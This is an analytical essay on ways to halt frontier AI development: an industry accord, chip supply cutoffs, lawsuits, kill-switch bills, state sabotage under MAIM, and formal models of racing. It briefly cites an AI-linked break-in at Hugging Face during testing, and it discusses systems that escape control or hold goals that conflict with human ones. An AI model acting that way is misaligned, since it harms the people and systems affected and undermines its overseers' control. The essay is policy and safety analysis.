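On 29 September 2026, Trump and representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its wording, quoted at length in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of checks:

- controls that monitor what its models can do and keep them from hacking into other systems
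- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees that problems get fixed

Directors already have authority over a chief executive, so a board that received an alarming audit could halt a project the same day, which regulation can't do. The companies also accept in the document that it may make sense to turn the commitments into law.

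However, a company that ignores its auditor breaks only a promise. The Accord has no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, so each company can choose who examines it and how. If the auditor finds a serious problem, the company still decides whether to stop.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan adds that the Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. Gan takes both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and doesn't offer them as forecasts. Making every company spend 25% of its computing power on safety,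 up from 5%, lowers the risk to 53.6%. If all three slow to the pace that would be best for them jointly, the risk falls to 4.1%.

The size of that difference depends on Gan's assumption that safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower company knows more when it reaches each dangerous stage. If researchers learned little from a delay, slowing down would help much less. Even then, the Accord's audits would leave each company with as much to gain from speeding up as before.

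### Chips and data centres

A developer can keep working while it challenges a legal order in court, but it can't train a model without computers. Nvidia designs most of the specialised chips for frontier AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Some developers also rent much of their computing power from Amazon, Microsoft, Google or another large cloud provider. A handful of companies, or the governments that regulate them, could therefore cut off a project's computing power without understanding its algorithms or persuading its staff.

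Cutting off computing power that a developer rents would have an immediate effect. The provider could close the account, and the training run would stop. Cutting off new chips works more slowly because the developer keeps the ones it has. Gan's model gives an idea of how much more slowly. In the model, a company's computing power normally doubles every six months, and the speed of research rises with its square root, so research capacity doubles every year. Suppose a company that would have finished the takeoff period in 18 months gets no new chips from the first day, and nothing else changes. With $\gamma = (\ln 2)/12$ as the monthly growth rate of research capacity, the period would last

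$$T = \frac{e^{18\gamma} - 1}{\gamma} = \frac{2^{1.5} - 1}{(\ln 2)/12} \approx 32 \text{ months.}$$

That is a delay of about 14 months, which could be very valuable. But if outsiders cut the supply only after 12 months, the company already has most of the computing power it needs, and it finishes after about 19 months instead of 18. These numbers depend on all of Gan's assumptions, but an embargo on new chips is clearly much less effective when outsiders wait until the danger is obvious.

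The United States already uses chip supply in this way against China, and Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier includes "holding the line on export controls". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) shows that these controls are hard to maintain. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

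Chinese developers also found they could rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, and Commerce did not issue a rule to address this until 16 November 2026. Its agents had spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, for suspected smuggling. The case went to the Justice Department in late 2025, after Nvidia's lawyers had contacted the agents. Commerce says it followed proper procedure. It did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026.

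The supply chain may still be useful for stopping a project. Smuggling a few thousand chips is much easier than secretly obtaining enough for the largest training runs, and better tracking would make both harder. Nvidia has begun requiring some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are.

Suppliers could stop many projects if they wanted to or had to, but they have strong commercial reasons not to cut off an American developer on their own initiative. Nvidia would lose a major customer, and several cloud companies have invested in the developers they supply. Google designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres, so no cloud provider can cut it off, although it still relies on outside manufacturers for new chips.

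### Asking a court for a freeze

Opponents of a project can stop it by persuading a judge, even if they can't persuade its suppliers. *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* (Atkins, 2026) reports that nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI, the AI division of SpaceX, in a California state court on 12 November 2026. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* lists the four plaintiffs as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

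They want an immediate injunction against developing or deploying any system more capable than each company's current best, according to *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026). Such an order would stop new models at the training stage, which neither the Commission's market powers nor the state reporting laws can do. People could still use the current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

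The plaintiffs rely on California's law against unfair business practices. They argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and endangering other people's computer systems, and they cite the Hugging Face break-in. They can also quote the companies' own leaders on the risk of catastrophe, whereas plaintiffs usually have to prove a danger that the company denies. The complaint cites Anthropic's 10 November filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, in which the company warned that even the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Under California law, a developer can't defend itself by saying that its AI caused the harm autonomously.

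The plaintiffs still face serious obstacles. California lets private parties sue under this law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice. The state's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that this can include staff time an organisation diverts to fighting the practice. A judge would also have to decide whether a catastrophe is likely enough to justify freezing five of the most valuable AI projects in the world. The judge would need a workable definition of "more capable", since a new model may be better at mathematics and worse at something else. Many judges would probably prefer to leave the decision to a legislature.

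State governments can sue too, and they don't have to show that they lost money. In June 2026 Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI over harm to children, and in September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded that it had already paused training its most capable models and would wait for additional safeguards. In October eight other states sued, asking courts to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values. No company can currently prove that, so such an order might amount to a ban.

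### Bills that would create new powers

Congress could settle many of these legal questions by explicitly authorizing someone to stop a project. Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would have 15 days to report an incident. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. A company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

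That is a real power to stop a system, but the bill applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that companies offer to others. A system must also have earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year, which might exclude a new model in its first year of sales. Incidents during structured testing don't count. The bill would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test of an unreleased model, even though Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in.

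The American AI Security Act, which Rep. Josh Gottheimer and Rep. Mike Lawler introduced in November, would let the government step in earlier. Developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a model before its first release and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The developer could generally release the model only after following the agency's recommendations. But the review wouldn't cover training or internal deployment, and if the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

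Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators also want to let the federal government block unsafe models and to impose a legal duty of care on AI companies. Their draft would override state AI laws, so a weak federal standard could replace stronger state protections.

Amodei's legislative outline is meant to cover the earlier stages of development. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reports that he proposes requiring risk assessments before a developer trains an advanced model or uses it internally. The government could block models it judged unsafe, and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

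Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project reply that regulating one model at a time will fail because nobody can reliably determine what a model might later do. They say companies could then continue dangerous work with official approval. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes much of the outline but doubts that Anthropic will fight for it. He says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have supported was an industry draft that would have let the government block a model only in cases of imminent catastrophic harm.

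Senator Bernie Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar's proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until Congress passes comprehensive rules. This partly avoids Westover and Sheffield's problem, because regulators wouldn't have to predict which advanced model is dangerous during the pause. Amodei objects that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An American ban wouldn't bind those states, so it would work only with an international agreement or some other way of stopping foreign projects.

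The Associated Press reported on 4 December 2026, in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, that there was still no clear consensus on which ideas could become law. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most Senate legislation needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill, supporters would need two thirds of each chamber to override him, which would take up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate if every member voted. Such a majority is possible, since some Republicans already support restrictions on AI and 64% of Americans told an AP-NORC poll in September that AI was developing too fast, but it would probably take a very alarming incident to produce one while Trump remains opposed.

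### Sabotage between rival states

A secret project run by a foreign government could ignore American courts and European fines, but rival states might still stop it by force. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes how this could work. It was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

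Suppose the United States were close to building a superintelligence. If the Americans kept control of it, they might be able to dominate China, and if they lost control, China could suffer along with everyone else. Either possibility gives China a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and the United States would have the same reasons to sabotage a Chinese project. If each side knows this, neither should expect a bid for dominance to succeed. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

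A state could begin by spying on a rival's AI project and then secretly interfere with its training runs. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply and, as a last resort, bomb the building. "Superintelligence Strategy" calls this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and argues that it already roughly describes the position of the major powers. To make it more stable, the paper recommends that states make clear what they would respond to and build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would be less likely to start a wider war.

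For the objection, the great attraction of MAIM is that it doesn't rely on anyone's goodwill. It does rely on a state being willing to attack, though. Let $q$ be the chance, in the state's own estimate, that a rival's project will end in dominance or disaster, and $s$ the chance that sabotage would prevent this. If the state would lose $L$ in such an outcome, and sabotage costs $C$, including any retaliation, it has reason to act when

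$$q\,s\,L > C.$$

If the loss is ten times the cost and sabotage works half the time, the state has to put $q$ above 20%.

Critics doubt that states could reliably estimate $q$. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A satellite can photograph a data centre but can't show which model is running there or how close it is to superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that assessments of its abilities are often badly wrong. A state might therefore miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one. A defender of MAIM can reply that the biggest projects need enormous buildings and thousands of employees, which intelligence agencies are good at finding and infiltrating. That seems right as long as progress depends on vast computing power, but less so if a much smaller project could do the same work.

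There is also no obvious moment to strike. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI systems can take over research gradually, and a state that tolerated last month's progress has to explain why this month's justifies bombing a data centre. States could agree on a limit in advance, perhaps on how much AI research may go on without human involvement, but they would need a way to check it and would face the problem of observation again.

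Sabotage may also only delay a project that has backups in several places, and the threat of sabotage gives projects good reason to hide and spread out. A delay could still leave time for negotiation. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation, MAIM relies on the threat of attacking a rival that hasn't attacked anyone. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a sudden shift in power could make states quick to use force in a crisis. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, answering critics later in 2025, defended deterrence as the best option available. They may be right even if deterrence is dangerous, since the alternative might be an unrestrained race.

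To step in, governments must also believe that superintelligence is near and would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues say that China does not yet appear determined to race to build it. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear weapons even from a rival with superintelligence. A government that agrees with him would expect to lose less if a rival built superintelligence, and so have less reason to risk a war to prevent it.

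Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states threaten to sabotage rivals' AI projects, is meant to deter bids for dominance, and a careless company may not appear to be making one. Suppose a rival government thinks a commercial model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and that sabotage has a 50% chance of preventing it. The government would have reason to attack only if the disaster would be more than 200 times as bad as the sabotage and any war that followed.

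## The case that competition defeats caution

Rivals can stop a dangerous project, but they can also lead a careful developer to go ahead with one. Suppose a company thinks its next model carries a 5% risk of disaster, and a competitor is two months behind with something similar. If the company waits, the competitor may release first. The world would then face much the same risk, and the company would have lost its market. So even honest, well-informed managers who are frightened of the risk could decide to release the model.

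This is the race argument, and it answers the objection without assuming that anyone is reckless or misjudges the danger. Its strength depends on how much a developer gains by cutting corners, how much it minds losing, and what it knows about its rivals. Several formal models are attempts to work out when these pressures outweigh caution.

### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out the best-known model, a version of which appeared in *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some capability $c$ and chooses a level of safety $s$, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is $c - s$, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and causes a disaster with probability $1 - s$, whatever precautions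 the other teams took.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works. Everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival builds an AI that works, the team gets $1 - e$, where $e$ is its enmity, the loss it feels when someone else wins. A team with $e = 0$ doesn't care who wins, while a team with $e = 1$ considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's advantage over the second team $\Delta$, and the leader's safety level $s_1$. The second team can win only by choosing a safety level below $s_1 - \Delta$, which would give it a payoff of just under $s_1 - \Delta$. If it stays in second place, the leader's AI works with probability $s_1$, and the second team gets $(1 - e)s_1$ on average. It therefore stays in second place as long as

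$$s_1 - \Delta \le (1 - e)s_1, \quad \text{which means} \quad s_1 \le \frac{\Delta}{e}.$$

The leader chooses the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake. That level is the leader's lead divided by enmity, capped at 1.

With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. With the same lead but enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level is 0.6, and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the leader in the second case chose 0.8 instead, the second team could win with a safety level just under 0.5. The second team's payoff would then be about 0.5, against 0.4 for letting the leader win, so it would cut its precautions and take the lead.

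Nobody knows how to measure a real company's lead on this scale, so these percentages aren't forecasts. More importantly, every team in the model knows exactly how dangerous its AI is and loses everything in a disaster. The leader would choose complete safety if it had no rivals. The case for careful developers relies heavily on a shared interest in survival, but the teams in the model have that interest and still race.

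### More teams and more information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own. They thought this was close to the situation in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but had little idea how hard AI would be to build.

Let capabilities fall anywhere between 0 and $\mu$ with equal likelihood, and let there be $n$ teams. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by $\varepsilon/\mu$. Winning instead of watching a rival win is worth $se$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. The cost is extra danger in the cases where it would have won anyway, which happens one time in $n$, so the cost is $\varepsilon/n$. Setting the two equal gives

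$$s = \frac{\mu}{en},$$

again up to a maximum of 1. More teams make everyone less safe because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own carelessness. A wider spread of capabilities makes everyone safer, because a small cut in precautions is then less likely to decide the race.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues' paper give the following risks of disaster when $\mu = 2$ and enmity is at its maximum of 1:

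| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

The race becomes more dangerous when teams know where they stand, because they can then see when cutting corners on safety would help them win. Without that information, a team has to weigh the average case, in which a small cut probably changes nothing. But if it can see a rival just ahead, it knows that a small cut would win the race, and the leader, knowing this too, has to cut first.

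In this model, it is always safest for teams to know no one's capability, not even their own, but the other comparisons have exceptions. When enmity and the spread of capabilities are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own. With two teams, enmity $e = 0.5$ and spread $\mu = 0.5$, the risk is about 67% when all capabilities are public and 78% when they are private. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own capability and the spread is wide. At $e = 0.5$ and $\mu = 5$, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%, because only teams with low capability take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

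The result depends heavily on the assumptions that safety always slows development and that teams choose their safety level once, with no chance to respond to what a rival does. Real developers can speed up or slow down from month to month. They also publish test results when they release a model, so Armstrong and colleagues' case of total ignorance describes today's industry poorly.

### Rivals that can respond

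*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed at any time, from a complete pause to full speed. Safety research advances at its own steady pace. A disaster is possible only when the more advanced company is above the level that safety research has reached. It can then strike at any moment, and it permanently ends both companies' profits.

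A company's profits grow at rate $\alpha$ as its own capability rises and shrink at rate $\beta$ as its rival's rises, with $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. Full speed is 1, and safety research moves at speed $g$, between 0 and 1. The companies can race, going at full speed forever, or pace themselves by staying level with safety research. For simplicity, suppose the rate of disaster is a constant $\lambda$ at any capability above the safe level.

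Profits grow faster by $(1 - g)(\alpha - \beta)$ when both companies race than when both pace. If $\lambda$ is below this figure, both companies prefer racing, and no promise to pace can last. A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up growth of $(1 - g)\alpha$. If $\lambda$ is above this larger figure, slowing down for a while is worthwhile even against a rival that never will, so a permanent race is no longer stable. If $\lambda$ is between the two figures, racing and pacing are both stable, because each company would do what it expected the other to do.

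In this model, two companies that care only about their own profits hold back without any government involvement, which supports the objection more than Armstrong and colleagues' model does. Concern for others, faster safety research and more patience would all make pacing easier. But pacing also depends on starting early enough. If capabilities are already far ahead of safety, a pause means a long wait at high risk, and the leading company does better by continuing to race.

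In this version, each company can see the other's progress. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between developing a model and releasing it, during which the rival can't see it. A company that has promised to pace itself can secretly run at full speed for the length of the delay. By the time the rival finds out, it can't catch up.

Fudenberg and Koh's equations determine how long a delay pacing can survive once the other quantities have values. One of their illustrations uses $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, a discount rate of 3 and safety research at half of full speed, which puts the two thresholds for $\lambda$ at 0.5 and 1. The units of time are arbitrary, so the last column below measures the delay by how far cheating could raise a company's profits, compared with pacing, before its rival's response reached the market.

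| Rate of disaster above the safe level | Can the companies keep pacing? | Longest delay, as extra profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No | None |
| 0.6 | Yes, if the delay is short | About 9% |
| 0.9 | Yes, if the delay is moderate | About 84% |
| 1 or more | Yes | No limit |

Secrecy does the most damage when the danger is real but moderate. If the danger is extreme, a company that expects its rival to hold back has no reason to cheat, even if nobody would notice for years. If the danger is low, the companies would race even if they could see each other's work.

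### What rivals should know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes a race more dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder. These results are compatible because developers learn different things, at different points, in the two models. In the first, teams learn how close the race is before making one irrevocable choice, so they know how tempting it is to cut corners but cannot respond if someone does. In the second, a company learns what its rival has been doing while it can still change its own speed. A company that cheats therefore gains less, because its rival responds quickly.

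When a company reveals its latest internal model, its rivals can check that it is keeping to an agreed pace, but they also learn how far behind they are. Disclosure probably helps if the companies have an agreement and can react quickly. But if they have no agreement and the race is nearly over, it may lead a company in second place to take one last gamble.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators embedded in the companies could report on internal progress before release. An evaluator could in principle confirm that a company was keeping to the agreed pace without publishing its exact position. For now, the embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised lack the full access this would require.

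Transparency causes a different problem when companies decide whether to stop altogether. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that too, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Fudenberg and Koh (2026) begin *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange and try to explain the difficulty.

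In this scenario, each of two companies keeps developing until it stops for good. The danger comes only from pushing the technology further, so it ends once both have stopped. If each company sees immediately when the other stops, and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where the extra profit from developing further while its rival stands still no longer makes up for the added risk. A company that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too.

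If each company is slow to learn that its rival has stopped, both may continue until disaster strikes, which in the model is then certain. A company that stopped would have to wait while its rival, not yet aware of this, kept advancing and adding to the danger. Faster news removes the outcome in which neither stops, but each company would then prefer to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

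Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops, whatever happens. If trust is low enough, the companies always race to disaster. At intermediate levels of trust, they could stop immediately or race forever. If trust is high, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

At intermediate trust, better monitoring can make matters worse before it makes them better. Suppose two companies plan to stop on the same day. If news takes a year to arrive, neither can afford to continue for a year just to check on the other, so both may stop as planned. If news takes a month, continuing for a month to make sure looks cheap, and the plan falls apart because both companies do it. If news takes an hour, there is almost nothing to gain by waiting, and a company that stops first knows that a rational rival will quickly follow. (The year, month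 and hour are only illustrations.)

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, concludes that any slowdown will need ways to share information and to verify both what companies report and what they do, much as nuclear arms control did. Clark co-founded Anthropic, so he is writing about a competition that includes his own company. The model supports his conclusion as long as verification is fast. A slow, partial inspection system could be worse than none, at least for companies that trust each other a little.

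### How many competitors, and what they compete for

A government could also affect the race by changing the number of companies in it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to bring catastrophe when it arrives.

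Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find a critical number of firms above which the firms continue to race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. A firm that drops out gives up its chance of the prize but still suffers if another firm causes a catastrophe. They say that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public project could help in some circumstances.

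Gan, whose model of the takeoff period appeared in the last section, distinguishes two reasons companies race. A company bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and it may win a commercial prize by arriving first. Gan measures both by how much an extra month of delay would have to improve the industry's safety before a company would accept the delay.

Let $V$ be the fall in cumulative hazard from one more month, $r$ the monthly discount rate and $N$ the number of companies. (Cumulative hazard is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period.) If the industry chose one speed for everyone, it would slow down until $V = r$. Companies that choose separately stop slowing down when

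$$V = Nr + \kappa(N - 1)\pi,$$

where $\kappa$ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning the prize, and $\pi$ is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With three companies and Gan's figures, $r$ is 0.25% a month, $\kappa$ is 0.075 and $\pi$ is one half. A common rule would keep adding months until another month was worth only 0.25%. Companies that bear a third of the hazard from their own speed, but don't compete for a prize, would stop at 0.75%. The prize raises the figure to about 8.3%, so racing companies refuse delays that would make everyone considerably safer.

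Gan works out what follows for different numbers of companies, each of which spends 5% of its computing power on safety:

| | Computing power spent on advancing AI | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three companies under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

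In this table, adding a company adds danger only if it changes how fast the companies go. If each additional company also brings its own danger, individual companies may slow down as the field grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan tried.

These results can't show that companies are racing this hard, because Gan assumed that three racing companies would spend half their computing power on advancing AI, then chose $\kappa$ to produce that behaviour. The model can only be used to work out what would have to be true to explain it. The prize's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap, but if companies already bear the full hazard of their own speed, the prize accounts for only 39%.

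One company can't achieve much alone. In Gan's model, when one of the three companies adopts the cautious speed, the other two slow down only part of the way. If all three promised to go slowly, each would still gain by breaking the promise. The model leaves out the pressure behind Amodei's Race to the Top, but companies would give up far more by copying a slowdown than by copying a published safety technique.

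Gan finds one form of openness that would end the race. If every company published its discoveries about how to make AI more capable as soon as it made them, all of them would advance together. A company that sped up would gain no lead and would bring the danger forward for itself as much as for anyone, so it would have the same reasons to slow down as the industry as a whole. But real companies publish late and keep their best ideas private, so they can still gain a lead. Published discoveries would also help foreign rivals and anyone who wanted to misuse them. Gan's result therefore gives little support to the kind of openness that companies might actually offer.

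### An experiment with paid participants

All these models assume that people respond to incentives in a calculated way. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave when they play a simple version of the race for money.

Participants recruited online played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, both chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half and also paid more that round. After the fifth round and each later one, the race had a 20% chance of ending, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The company in front at the end won 100 units of the game's currency. If the two were level, each won 50.

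A player who finished first or tied could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant difference. They also expected people's general appetite for risk, measured with a separate choice between gambles, to predict who chose Unsafe, but it didn't. They later added the 10% group to test a prediction that differences would show up at lower risk.

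The prize may help to explain the first result. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins outright, with only a ninth of the maximum setback risk, and earns an average of about 103 units in the 60% group and 99 in the 90% group. Choosing Unsafe once is therefore much more profitable than never doing so in both groups. The groups' average earnings differ much more for players who choose Unsafe every round.

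After seeing these results, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns. Their main regressions covered 338 participants and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards. The clearest pattern was that people responded to their opponents. When the race was level and a participant had just chosen Safe, their odds of choosing Unsafe next were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe rather than Safe. People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it later, though this link was weaker in the most detailed analysis.

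The evidence for the finding in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This association was barely significant (p = 0.048) in an analysis that accounted for the first-round choice and not significant (p = 0.113) in one that didn't. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe against an opponent who chose Safe, the estimates suggest that those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The data better support the claim that copying a rival drives unsafe development, although Fernández Domingos and Han caution that even this pattern may not be cause and effect.

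Everyone in the experiment had a rival. Without a comparison group of people developing the technology alone, the results can't show that competition made anyone less careful. The setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment can't show how people would act if their choice might kill billions of others, including their families.

Participants in the experiment also have no board, safety staff, regulator or reputation to protect after the session. These might make a real company more careful, but investors and prizes worth far more than 100 units might make it less so. The experiment modestly supports one part of the race argument, that people cut corners in response to others doing so. It provides very little evidence about how often an AI company would do this when the stakes are catastrophic.

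### When a race leaves room for caution

Armstrong and colleagues' formula also shows how the objection could still hold. The leader chooses complete safety whenever its lead is at least as large as its enmity. This is one argument for American controls on chip exports to China, since a longer lead would give American companies more room to slow down. But a two-year lead over China doesn't give that room to a company whose nearest competitor is across San Francisco and two months behind.

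Enmity may matter more. At maximum enmity, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Almost nobody believes that if the disaster is human extinction. An executive might hate to lose to a competitor and still much prefer losing to dying. With enmity of 0.1, a lead of only 0.1 is enough for complete safety. The race argument is therefore weakest for the worst disasters, as long as developers recognise how bad they are. It is stronger for disasters that a company could survive, and for governments that see a rival's victory as the end of their country's independence.

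Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on their model to examine a promise by AI companies to share any enormous profits. A company that expects part of the winner's profits has less to lose by coming second. Such promises are easiest to make before anyone knows who will win, but they must still hold afterwards. The paper also notes that firms may prefer a rival's success to a disaster if being first isn't a large advantage, or if the disaster would damage the wider economy.

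Safety may also cost less speed than the model assumes. Suppose each unit of safety costs $k$ units of capability instead of one. The same reasoning as before then gives the leader a safety level of

$$s_1 = \frac{\Delta}{ke},$$

up to 1. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 1, halving the cost of safety doubles the leader's safety from 0.3 to 0.6, and at $k = 0.3$ the leader can be completely safe. If safety work makes a product better, $k$ is negative and the race rewards it. Some safety work is like this. Training a chatbot to follow instructions reliably makes it more useful as well as safer, and Waymo's caution seems to have helped its business. But spending three months investigating a worrying test result, or deciding not to use a powerful model internally, costs a company time whatever it learns. These are also the precautions that matter most if the danger is loss of control.

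Without a race, developers would still stand to lose less than the world as a whole. Even Gan's common rule maximises only the companies' joint profits, without counting everyone else's losses.

Finally, people can bring about a race by predicting one. In the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies race or pace depending on what they expect each other to do, and in *Racing to Ruin*, low enough trust makes a race inevitable. A politician or executive who insists that the other side will never slow down therefore encourages the belief that makes racing sensible.

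Rendall and colleagues think there is a real danger that competition between the United States and China will defeat caution. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should work on safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that everyone could lose.

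Defenders of the race can reply that the rivalry predates the speeches about it, and that a country that slows down while its rival speeds up may not get a second chance. This would be a strong argument if China were set on reaching superintelligence first whatever the United States did. Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that yet, though the American speeches give Chinese officials some reason to reconsider whether to race.

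## The case that careful developers would still misjudge the danger

A developer with no rivals and the best intentions could still release a catastrophic model because it wrongly thought the model was safe. LeCun's rule, that you don't build a system if you realise it isn't safe, only helps if the developer recognises the danger. Unlike the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race, which knew exactly how dangerous their AI was and cut corners anyway, this developer would stop if it knew.

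*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) similarly distinguishes four ways one team could deploy an AI system that humanity would not survive. The team might not recognise that the system is too powerful for anyone to stop, or that its goals conflict with human ones. It might also deploy the system involuntarily, or do so on purpose. A treaty that ended the race would remove one motive for deploying a dangerous system on purpose. But a team that had failed to recognise the danger would benefit only if it used the extra time to find out what it had missed.

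### The most optimistic developer decides

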